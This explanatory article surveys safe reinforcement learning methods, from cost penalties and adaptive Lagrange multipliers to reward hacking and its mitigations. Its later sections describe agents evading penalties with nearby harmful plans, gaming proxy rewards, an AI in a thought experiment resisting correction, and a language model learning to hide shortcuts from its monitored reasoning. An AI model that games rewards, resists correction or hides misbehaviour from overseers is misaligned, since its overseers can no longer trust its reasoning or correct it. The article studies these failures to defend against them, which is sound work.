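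Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. Three broke the safety rule by falling over, and the fourth by touching the ground with its head. The algorithm simulated ten steps ahead and recalculated C after every episode from the highest and lowest rewards so far. It earned at least as much reward as four safe-learning methods without a world model, with a fraction of their violations during training. With C = 0, it learned about as fast but had more violations. When they set C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations, but the robots' rewards rose more slowly.

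*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies a single penalty p, subtracted from the agent's reward on failure. It proves that above a finite threshold p*, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and earns as much reward as any safe policy could. Raising p further doesn't change the value of any recoverable state, because an optimal policy never incurs the penalty from there. In the attainable utility preservation (AUP) gridworlds, by contrast, the penalty also applied to finishing the task, so a large penalty weight λ kept the agent from finishing.

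The proof requires a deterministic environment, an upper limit on the time between losing control and failing, and exact values. Operators can seldom calculate p* because it depends on which states are recoverable, but the formula shows what makes it large. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and earns 1 per unit of time while falling off the edge. Rewards lose 63% of their value per unit of time. With the shelf length and speed from Massiani and colleagues' plots, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five. They conclude that an operator should penalise the earliest event after which failure is certain, which here is crossing the edge.

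The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In another example, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the satellite earns 1 at its target position and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 whenever its distance is about right, whatever its speed, it can collect reward while already moving too fast to avoid failure, so the penalty must be at least 111. If the reward instead discourages speed and the use of thrusters, the penalty must be at least 136, because some safe states then have low values.

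An operator who can't calculate p* might choose an enormous penalty. Massiani and colleagues warn that this can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Cai and Hsu replaced their collision penalty partly for this reason. It is also unknown whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network stores the values, because correcting the value of an unsafe state can change the values of safe ones.

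### Harm that is only probable

The worst-case calculation fails when harm is a matter of chance. Suppose an action earns one extra unit of reward and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. The expected penalty is λ/1,000, so the agent takes the action unless λ is above 1,000. If the operator chooses λ = 2,000 for safety, an error of 0.0005 in the estimated probability shifts the score by one unit of reward.

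No penalty weight λ is large enough for every case. Suppose the operator will accept a risk of up to 1%. An action with a risk of 1.1% is too dangerous and one with a risk of 0.9% is acceptable, but their expected penalties differ by only 0.002λ. If the more dangerous action earns one more unit of reward, λ must exceed 500 to reverse the choice. The required λ grows without limit as the two risks get closer.

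Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their formula to random outcomes, but when rewards are between 0 and 1, no positive penalty C satisfies the inequality from which they derive their lower limit on C. They call an action safe if the agent can keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below p. The limit on C has the denominator qγᴴ − p, where q is the smallest probability that an unsafe action leads to harm within H steps. As they note, q can't be larger than p, so the denominator is negative.

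Even the best possible penalty may not produce the behaviour the operator wants. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is or take a rewarded step that leads to failure. Given the risk the operator allows, the best policy takes the step 10% of the time. This policy is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 10, where both actions have the same score. At that penalty, always taking the step and never taking it are also optimal, so a learning algorithm may settle on either.

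### A cost budget

If the operator can say how much cost is acceptable, an algorithm can search for the weight. The operator sets a budget d, and training works with the quantity

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. The weight λ is then a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ:

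λ ← max(0, λ + k (J_c − d)),

where k is a small step size. The weight rises while costs are over budget and falls while they are under it.

Suppose the delivery robot from the first example has a budget of 0.2 for the chance of hitting someone, and the algorithm updates λ after every trip. A trip through the crowded corridor, with a risk of 0.30, raises λ by 0.10k. A trip through the loading bay, with a risk of 0.02, lowers it by 0.18k. λ settles near 9.7, where the two routes have equal scores, and the robot switches between them, taking the crowded corridor on about 64% of trips. The average risk matches the budget of 0.2, but most trips have a risk of 0.30. The robot never takes the side corridor, which would keep every trip within the budget at a risk of 0.15.

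A fixed weight can leave an agent's cost far below or far above its budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on HASARD, a set of tasks that an agent does from first-person images. One method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, without using the budget. At the middle difficulty level of a task with a budget of 5, this agent did almost nothing, with a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.03. The paper's own method, which adjusts λ, got a reward of 44.02 at a cost of 4.67. In another task with the same level and budget, the agent with the simple penalty had a cost of 15.56, more than three times the budget.

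### Delays in adjusting λ

The standard update reacts slowly because it adds up past violations. Suppose the budget is 25, the step size is 0.1 and costs stay at 45 for ten updates. Each update raises λ by 2, for a total of 20. If costs then fall to 20, each update lowers λ by only 0.5, so it takes 40 updates to undo the increase. In the meantime, the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. Once λ is low again, costs can climb well over budget before λ rises enough to reduce them, and the cycle repeats.

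In control engineering, a rule that responds only to the accumulated error is called an integral controller. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel replaced this rule with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also responds to the current error and how fast it is changing. A fast-growing error can then raise λ before a large total has built up.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to set λ. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the other factors that raise or lower costs, such as noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to compensate. It also tightens the budget gradually, starting from the agent's current cost, so that λ doesn't jump at the beginning of training.

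The three rules were tested with four standard training algorithms on two simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of training during which costs were over budget.

| Task | Training algorithm | Standard rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pushing a box | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| Car pushing a box | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| Car pushing a box | DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| Car pushing a box | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
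| Racing car driving to a goal | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| Racing car driving to a goal | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| Racing car driving to a goal | DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| Racing car driving to a goal | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest figure in every row, although its improvement for the racing car with DDPG and TD3 was no larger than the variation between runs. Even in the best case, the agent exceeded its safety limit for 29% of training, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot that learns among people. The agents were safer by the end of training. On a swimming task with PPO, the final violation rate was 14% for ADRC and 28% for PID, with nearly equal rewards.

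ADRC still needs some tuning. When Zhang and colleagues varied one of its settings between 0.01 and 1 on the racing task with PPO, the violation rate ranged from 20% to 70%, compared with the 79% they measured for PID.

### Abrupt switching

Working out the best λ from scratch at each update would remove the delay, but tiny changes in cost could then switch the penalty between zero and its maximum. For a fixed policy with average cost c, the best λ is the value between 0 and some maximum that minimises λ(d − c), where d is the budget. This value is 0 if c is slightly below d and the maximum if c is slightly above it. The standard update avoids these jumps by changing λ in small steps, which is also why it lags.

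Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve. They add a term λ²/(2β) that makes large multipliers expensive, where β controls how strongly λ responds. They also take into account which attempts at the task the policy is likely to favour. The resulting multiplier satisfies

λ = β (c + m − d), limited to the range from 0 to the maximum,

where m is another average of the attempts' costs, with more weight on those that scored well after the penalty. (Because m depends on λ, a short numerical search finds the solution.) The penalty can start before costs reach the budget. If every attempt has the same cost, then m = c, and λ starts to rise at half the budget. The next table shows this case with the settings from their experiments: a budget of 25, β = 0.1 and a maximum of 10.

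| Cost of every attempt | Exact multiplier | Smooth multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 5.5 |

On simulated robots that had to run without going too fast, this rule kept costs within budget more often than the standard one. The share of training updates with costs over budget fell from 38.7% to 6.7% for a four-legged robot and from 41.7% to 13.0% for a two-legged one. Final reward was almost unchanged for the first robot and slightly higher for the second. The multiplier λ changed about ten times as much per update as under the standard rule, so the improvement didn't come from keeping λ steady.

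The result did not come only from starting the penalty early, either. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the current average cost c out of the formula and compares m with half the budget. When every attempt has the same cost, this version gives the same multipliers as in the table. For the four-legged robot, however, it was over budget in 24.8% of updates.

However, smoothing can leave costs above the budget. In the table's example, λ is only 2.5 when costs are exactly on budget. If the task needs λ = 5 to keep them there, the rule will settle at a weight below 5, and costs will stay over budget. Yu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the excess that shrinks as β grows, but a larger β also makes λ react more sharply. Their proofs cover policies stored in tables but not neural networks, which they test only in experiments.

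### A different weight for each state

A single λ weighs cost against reward the same way in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this makes an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They train a neural network to output a multiplier λ(x) for each state x. They also apply the safety requirement to each state separately, so a low cost in one state can't make up for a high cost in another.

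Earlier multiplier networks were unstable. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so raising the multiplier at a hazard can also raise it in nearby safe states. When the policy changes and the agent stops visiting a hazard, further training can erase the high multiplier there.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They first compute a target for each state,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the expected future cost from state x and ρ is a positive number. They then train the network to match these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. They also add a penalty on the square of the violation to the policy's objective, so that the policy responds to a violation before the multipliers have caught up. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% at a time while violations remain too large, up to a fixed maximum.

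Across eight simulated tasks, this method had the best overall combination of reward and cost of the methods compared, and it oscillated much less than an earlier multiplier network. In a task with obstacles, the learned multipliers rose with speed in the area around an obstacle, where a faster agent needs more room to brake, and fell with speed inside it, because a faster agent leaves sooner. The convergence proof makes strong assumptions, including that costs are a convex function of the policy and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

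### A planning limit that follows the policy

Latyshev and colleagues adjust a limit on the planner's search instead of a weight. Their system, SPOWL, discards plans whose predicted cost is above the average for the policy's own suggestions. They chose a moving limit because a fixed one doesn't suit an agent that is still learning.

Suppose that early in training, the policy's imagined plans have predicted costs of 6, 8 and 10. A fixed limit of 1 might reject every plan the search finds. SPOWL's limit is 8, so the planner can choose a plan that improves on the policy. Later, the policy's plans might have predicted costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. SPOWL's limit is then 0.2, while the fixed limit would still allow plans with five times that cost.

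SPOWL trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier and a strict cost threshold of 0.1, which gradually tightens the limit on the planner as well. After the search, the agent carries out the planned action only if the critics estimate that its reward is at least as high as that of the policy's own action and its cost is no higher. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action.

This removes the need to guess a limit for the planner, but the limit is loose when the policy's own plans are predicted to cause a lot of harm. The same learned networks also predict the harm from both the policy's plans and the planner's, so both predictions are subject to the same errors.

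### Adjusting λ while the agent is at work

All of these methods need a training phase in which the agent can exceed its budget and learn from it. Overman and Bayati instead adjust λ after deployment, without retraining anything. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1 and applies the rule

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η (ℓₜ − α),

where α is the rate of harm that the operator will tolerate and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and one safe action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one harmful one, so λ stays level when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target.

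Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss. Adding up all the updates shows that after t + 1 actions, the average loss is exactly

α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η (t + 1)).

The average can therefore exceed the target only if λ has risen, and λ can't rise forever. Above some weight λ̄, the penalty outweighs any advantage that another action could have, so the agent always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati assume that this action is harmless, so λ then falls again and can never exceed λ̄ + η. The average loss is therefore at most

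α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / (t + 1).

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. If λ̄ = 1 and λ starts at 0, the limit with the settings above is 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000.

The agent played the MACHIAVELLI game mentioned earlier ten times, for 100 actions each. A target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward from 54.0 to 49.0, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. An agent that always took the baseline action earned 35.0. At the 10% target, λ peaked at 0.57 on average, a value the operator didn't have to know in advance.

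The guarantee requires a safe baseline action in every situation. In the games, Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that number. A car on a winding road may have no action that is certain to be harmless, and the proof doesn't apply if the baseline can cause harm.

The penalty must also distinguish harmful actions from the baseline. If the smaller models that rate the actions give a harmful one the same ratings as the baseline, the penalty is zero and no weight λ will prevent the action. Overman and Bayati show that the required weight is at most B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in usefulness of any action over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If B is 10, a weight of 2 is enough when κ = 5, but it may take a weight of 100 when κ = 0.1.

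The rule also needs a judge, whether a person or a system, to report the harm. Overman and Bayati prove that delayed reports only postpone convergence, and that random errors average out if they are equally likely to go in either direction. Consistent errors remain, so if the judge misses half of all harmful actions, a reported rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 10%.

Even with perfect reports, the rule controls only the long-run rate of harm. It is a poor fit for rare catastrophes because it raises λ only after harm happens. In the worst case, with λ̄ = 1, a starting value of 0 and the settings above, the agent causes harm 11 times in a row before λ is high enough to stop it. Setting α to one in a million wouldn't help, because λ would still rise by only about 0.1 after each harm.

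An operator who has a good estimate of λ̄ can reduce this early harm by starting λ near it. The agent then takes the baseline action almost everywhere at first. If α is above zero, each safe action lowers λ slightly, and λ keeps falling until the agent causes harm again. With α = 0, λ never falls, so any caution the agent gains after a harm is permanent.

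## Plans that avoid the penalty and keep the harm

If a harmful action carries no penalty, an operator can't prevent it by raising λ. Sometimes the penalty is missing because the detector made a mistake. But even a detector that works perfectly can let harm through if the penalised feature covers only part of what the operator wants to avoid.

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the low-impact objective with Levinstein, gives the example of a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Suppose the operator responds with a penalty of 100 for breaking white vases, and the plans have these invented scores:

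| Plan | Score before penalty | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush and break a white vase | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Rush and break a blue vase | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Work carefully | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The robot now breaks a blue vase. It has given up only 0.2 points, and the owner still has a broken vase.

### When a large penalty isn't enough

Assume that the penalty is large enough to push every flagged plan below every unflagged one. Leaving ties aside, the planner then picks a harmful plan exactly when

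max U(harmful, unflagged) > max U(harmless, unflagged),

where U is the score before the penalty. The weight λ doesn't appear in this condition, so raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. The right-hand side leaves out flagged plans because a false alarm can rule out a harmless plan too. If the detector wrongly flagged careful work, the robot would break a blue vase even if careful work scored 9.9.

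The operator can meet the condition by flagging more plans or by raising the score of harmless work. If breaking a red vase scores 9.7 and breaking a green one 9.6, the operator needs a penalty for each colour, and the robot works carefully only after the operator has flagged every harmful plan that scores above 7. If the owner instead moves the vases away from the robot's path, careful work may take hardly any longer than rushing. Once careful work scores above 9.8, the penalty on white vases is enough.

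An operator who counts only broken white vases will see the number fall to zero while the robot's reward falls by just 2%. A successful penalty would produce the same figures if a good harmless plan were available. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to measure the harm separately from the penalised feature, as Wainwright and Eckersley did when they counted damage to yellow patterns as well as green ones.

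### Why a wider search makes the condition easier to meet

A planner can't choose a plan that it never considers. Suppose that one candidate plan in a thousand breaks a blue vase, while careful work is so common that every search includes it. If the planner draws N plans at random, the chance that at least one of them breaks a blue vase is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. That is about 10% for 100 plans and 40% for 512. For 3,072 plans, the number that the planner of Evers and colleagues draws in six rounds, it is 95%. (Their later rounds concentrate on the best plans found so far, so the real chance would differ.)

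A wider search can also find better harmless plans, and if one of them scores 9.9, the extra search helps. But there is reason to expect harmful plans to gain more, because a harmless plan has to avoid damaging anything people care about, including things nobody wrote down, while an unflagged harmful plan only has to avoid the items on the list. In the robot's case, even a narrow search finds careful work, which scores low because care takes time, and searching further doesn't change that.

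A penalty can therefore pass tests in which the planner runs only a small search, then fail when the operator gives the planner more computing time or a world model that covers more kinds of action. The penalty and the detector have not changed, but the planner can find more plans that evade them.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing. The name refers to the plan that most resembles a forbidden one without triggering the prohibition.

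Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 for that. It then considers cocaine instead. When they penalise every listed drug, it plans to invent an unlisted one. When they penalise any drug the AI forces on people, it considers building a separate machine to force drugs on them, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. After each correction, its behaviour looks acceptable until its options expand again. Eventually it becomes capable enough to resist further corrections, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

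The argument depends on three conditions, and they don't hold equally well for every system.

A penalty leads an AI to a similar harmful plan only if the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever favoured the forbidden option also favours similar options. A learned planner chooses actions this way by design. Breaking the white vase scored well because rushing saves time, and rushing past the blue vase saves almost as much. A machine that repeats a fixed routine wouldn't look for a substitute if one step were deleted. Doing without rollouts doesn't avoid the problem, because training a policy on rewards is itself a search for behaviour that scores well.

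Substitutes for a penalised plan are also harder to foresee when the setting is too rich for anyone to describe all of the neighbouring options. Yudkowsky contrasts the real world with noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays almost the same role. The room with two vases is just as easy to check, because it has only four states. But a substitute can turn up even among few options. The MACHIAVELLI agent that robbed a wounded man instead of killing him was choosing from a short list.

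Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. People can't identify every good move in chess, but a chess program doesn't need an endless list of corrections, because the rules define checkmate exactly. Yudkowsky adds that an early, poor chess program might keep moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmers forbade this, the program might well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

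The text games of Hendrycks and colleagues show how much it matters that the penalty covers nearly every harmful act. When the penalty used the true labels, which had that coverage, the agent found few harmful substitutes for the penalized acts. But those labels took months of work, and the labelers had fixed source code to read.

Yudkowsky doubts that a few examples could replace such a list outside a game. The single word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules that is very complicated to describe. "Make them happy, but not in a weird way" seems like a simple instruction to people because they already share the values that determine what counts as weird. He therefore recommends limiting AI systems to a conservative set of approved strategies, instead of allowing every strategy that isn't on a list of forbidden ones.

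### Evidence from a naval wargame

Yudkowsky's own evidence is an analogy with people. When a law bans a profitable practice, some businesses adopt the closest practice that is still legal. A reader of Armstrong's work on the problem suggested the case of Eurisko, a computer program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame.

The rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko led Lenat to consider using warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules allowed such swaps, but players had used them only in desperation. The tournament's directors responded by slowing the swaps from 1982 onwards. According to Lenat, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One of them favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's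 agility.

Lenat's account only partly supports the reader's description of this as a program finding a nearby unblocked strategy several times. Both tactics remove damaged ships from the fighting, but sinking a ship isn't a slight variation on swapping it. The directors' own changes helped create the second loophole, so it wasn't a neighbouring strategy they had forgotten to block. The case is better evidence of a related problem, that a correction can open new gaps while closing an old one. The directors also changed the rules of the game rather than Eurisko's goal, and the unusual fleet harmed nobody.

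### Two replies

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered Yudkowsky in the comments on the article. He agreed that a system that maximises some quantity and relies on an improvised penalty to rule out bad solutions looks "totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He added that a design with this problem will probably fail for many other reasons too, and that people who can't define what they want need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. Yudkowsky suggested that they might disagree about whether advanced agents will end up searching for a maximum even if people design them to seek human approval.

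Christiano's prediction hasn't held for limited systems. Qu and colleagues' driving planner maximises a score minus a penalty, and the penalty reduced its collisions with pedestrians. The planner searches over 1.6 seconds of driving, where there are few harmful options and the detector recognises most of them. Christiano's main point concerns systems with far broader options, so this result doesn't refute it.

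Armstrong replies that the agent could learn from the corrections. After seeing separate penalties for breaking white, blue, red and black vases, a person would conclude that the owner doesn't want any vases broken. An agent could likewise treat each penalty as an example of a more general rule and try to infer that rule. Armstrong points out that some generalising is unavoidable, since even "don't break white vases" has to apply in every room and in any light.

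One reader thought neural networks might do this naturally, because they tend to learn simple patterns and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this works only when the rule people want is also the simplest. If a person presses a button to give the agent its reward, the simplest explanation of the evidence may be that the goal is to have the button pressed. The agent would then have a reason to get it pressed by any means. Armstrong had raised a similar worry, that an agent given enough corrections might learn to manipulate the people who make them. He left open whether examples could be rich enough for an agent to infer rules about very different kinds of harm.

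The classifiers in MACHIAVELLI already generalise in this way, from labelled scenes in some games to unseen scenes in others, and they detect about 90% of harmful actions. An operator who trains a detector on many examples therefore gets a much better penalty than one who lists colours. But the planner will still favour plans that the learned rule misses, and it may favour them more as it searches more plans.

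### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

The white-vase penalty is an example of a broader problem. Designers often reward or penalise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. A proxy can track the goal well while an agent behaves normally, but stop tracking it once the agent optimises the proxy. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

Suppose that in ordinary use the robot works carefully on 90% of jobs, breaks a white vase on 9% and breaks a blue vase on 1%. The operator wants a penalty of 100 for breaking any vase but has applied it only to white ones. Over these jobs, the robot's score has a correlation of 0.94 with the score the operator intends, so an operator who checked past records would think the penalty was excellent. But if the robot then maximises its score, it breaks a blue vase on every job.

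Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy reward R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if the two have a correlation of r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

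J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where J is the expected discounted reward. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. The comparison with the base policy supplies a threshold, so a merely mediocre result doesn't count as hacking.

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when the researchers optimised the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps stood still.

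### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from the base policy and train the agent to maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ √(1 − r²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The occupancy measure μ gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 under the new policy's occupancy measure. It becomes very large when the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does. λ should be smaller when the correlation is closer, because the operator has less reason to distrust the proxy.

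In the vase example, λ is about 9.5. The square root of the divergence is 0.33 for a robot that always works carefully and 9.95 for one that always breaks a blue vase. Their final scores are about 3.8 and −85, so careful work scores higher even though nobody has mentioned blue vases. The robot can score slightly higher by mixing plans. The best mixture breaks a blue vase on about 1.2% of jobs, close to the ordinary 1%, because the penalty discourages new harm without removing existing harm.

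Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward. If the gain in proxy reward, divided by σ, is larger than √((1 − r²)χ²), the new policy also earns more true reward than the base policy. The proof assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. An operator also has to guess r, because calculating it requires the true reward.

They tested the method in five simulated settings, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the insulin proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. For the language model, a smaller reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done in 2022 to study over-optimisation. In the gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered to it. The table gives the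 true reward, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on unfamiliar actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on unfamiliar states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |
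| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every case. The insulin results show why comparing actions isn't enough. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step incurs only a small penalty for differing from the base policy's actions, yet over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unfamiliar states applies as soon as glucose levels become unusual. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent.

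For each kind of penalty, the table reports the weight that gave the most true reward. An operator couldn't choose the weight that way, but the penalty on states and actions also worked over a wider range of weights. In the pandemic simulation, the agent recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this method still trusts one particular proxy. They instead consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the proxy scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the agent maximises

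r E[R̃] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[R̃]²).

Across five environments, their agents earned more worst-case reward than agents trained with the earlier method, and their results varied less as the correlation changed. The advantage comes from how the formula ranks policies. A little algebra shows that the formula is positive exactly when Laidlaw and colleagues' limit is, so it doesn't prove any additional policy to be better than the base policy.

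Both methods resemble Yudkowsky's set of approved strategies, with past behaviour as the approved set and a gradual penalty instead of a firm boundary. They share its drawback of discouraging unusual plans even when those plans are harmless. If the cleaning robot found a quick technique that broke nothing, but had used it on only 1% of past jobs, the technique would lose about 94 points, the same as breaking blue vases.

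### Training pressure on a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as taking a shortcut (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model can learn to stop mentioning misbehaviour but continue it.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on how training affects written reasoning. Google estimated the effect from an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

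These percentages are shares of a total that was probably growing. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. It doesn't establish that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened during training anyway.

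The case resembles the vase example. If the pressure penalized mentioning a shortcut, the model could take the same shortcut without mentioning it and get the same reward with no penalty. An unblocked strategy could hardly be closer to the blocked one. The pressure also made the problem harder for the operator to notice, since anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts while the model was taking more.

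### Refusing to learn from a suspicious reward

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop an agent from learning a harmful strategy in the first place. Many agents store each step of experience, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and train on the stored steps repeatedly. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) adds a check before the agent stores a new step:

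1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward that its own learned reward model predicted. If the two are close, it stores the step without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without it.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and critic, which it holds fixed for the comparison.
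4. It stores the step if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the step and restarts the task.

The score has the same form as U in a TD-MPC planner, so the agent checks whether learning from the new step would lead to behaviour it currently rates as worse.

In one test, an agent walks up and down a corridor and moves a box by stepping on arrows. Its task is to move the box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 whenever the agent presses it. An ordinary learner kept returning to the cell and pushed the box downwards. The MCVL agent had first trained in a version without the fault, so its reward model didn't include the bonus. The copy that trained on the bonus headed for the bottom of the corridor and scored worse, so the agent discarded the step. In another version, the cell that gave the reward of 5 was at the top, where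 pressing it didn't interfere with the task, and the agent stored every step and learned the best policy.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. The ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, while the MCVL agents performed about as well as agents that learned from the true reward. Training the robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

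They also tried storing each suspicious step with a large negative reward instead of discarding it. This worked less well. The penalties made the copies less likely to learn the harmful strategy during the check, so the check could no longer show where a new step would lead.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions with no check. These agents did as well as agents given the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The method failed badly in a gridworld where the shortest path crosses a cell that is penalized only when a supervisor is present. Nine of ten runs there scored lower than the worst run with the true reward, while MCVL did as well as the agents that had the true reward. In one run with a simulated robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model.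 This risk is greater where an agent has little experience.

### What the check can guarantee

If the agent's score for a policy is never off by more than ε, MCVL rejects any step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, compared with training without it. It also never rejects a step that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. The error satisfies

ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q,

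where ε_R is the largest error in the reward model, ε_Q is the largest error in the critic and n is the number of simulated steps. With the paper's usual settings for gridworlds, n = 30 and γ = 0.95, this is about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. If the reward model is off by up to 0.1 and the critic by up to 1, the guarantee covers only losses above about 3.6, on a scale where a return can't exceed 20. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so smaller losses could add up. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be tighter, because the same errors affect both scores and largely cancel.

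MCVL depends on early experience that contains no reward hacking. Without it, the method did no better than an ordinary learner. In the corridor, 300 initial training steps were enough in every run. Random movement gave the robots clean data because it was unlikely to trigger the faults, but the gridworld agents needed a version of each task with the fault removed. The check became less reliable when the full task differed more from the initial one. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten caused mistakes, even though the change was purely visual.

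The agent also needs a way to predict what really happens. In a gridworld where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only because it was given a model of the true state of the plants. A learned world model was tested only in the corridor, where it worked as well as the real environment.

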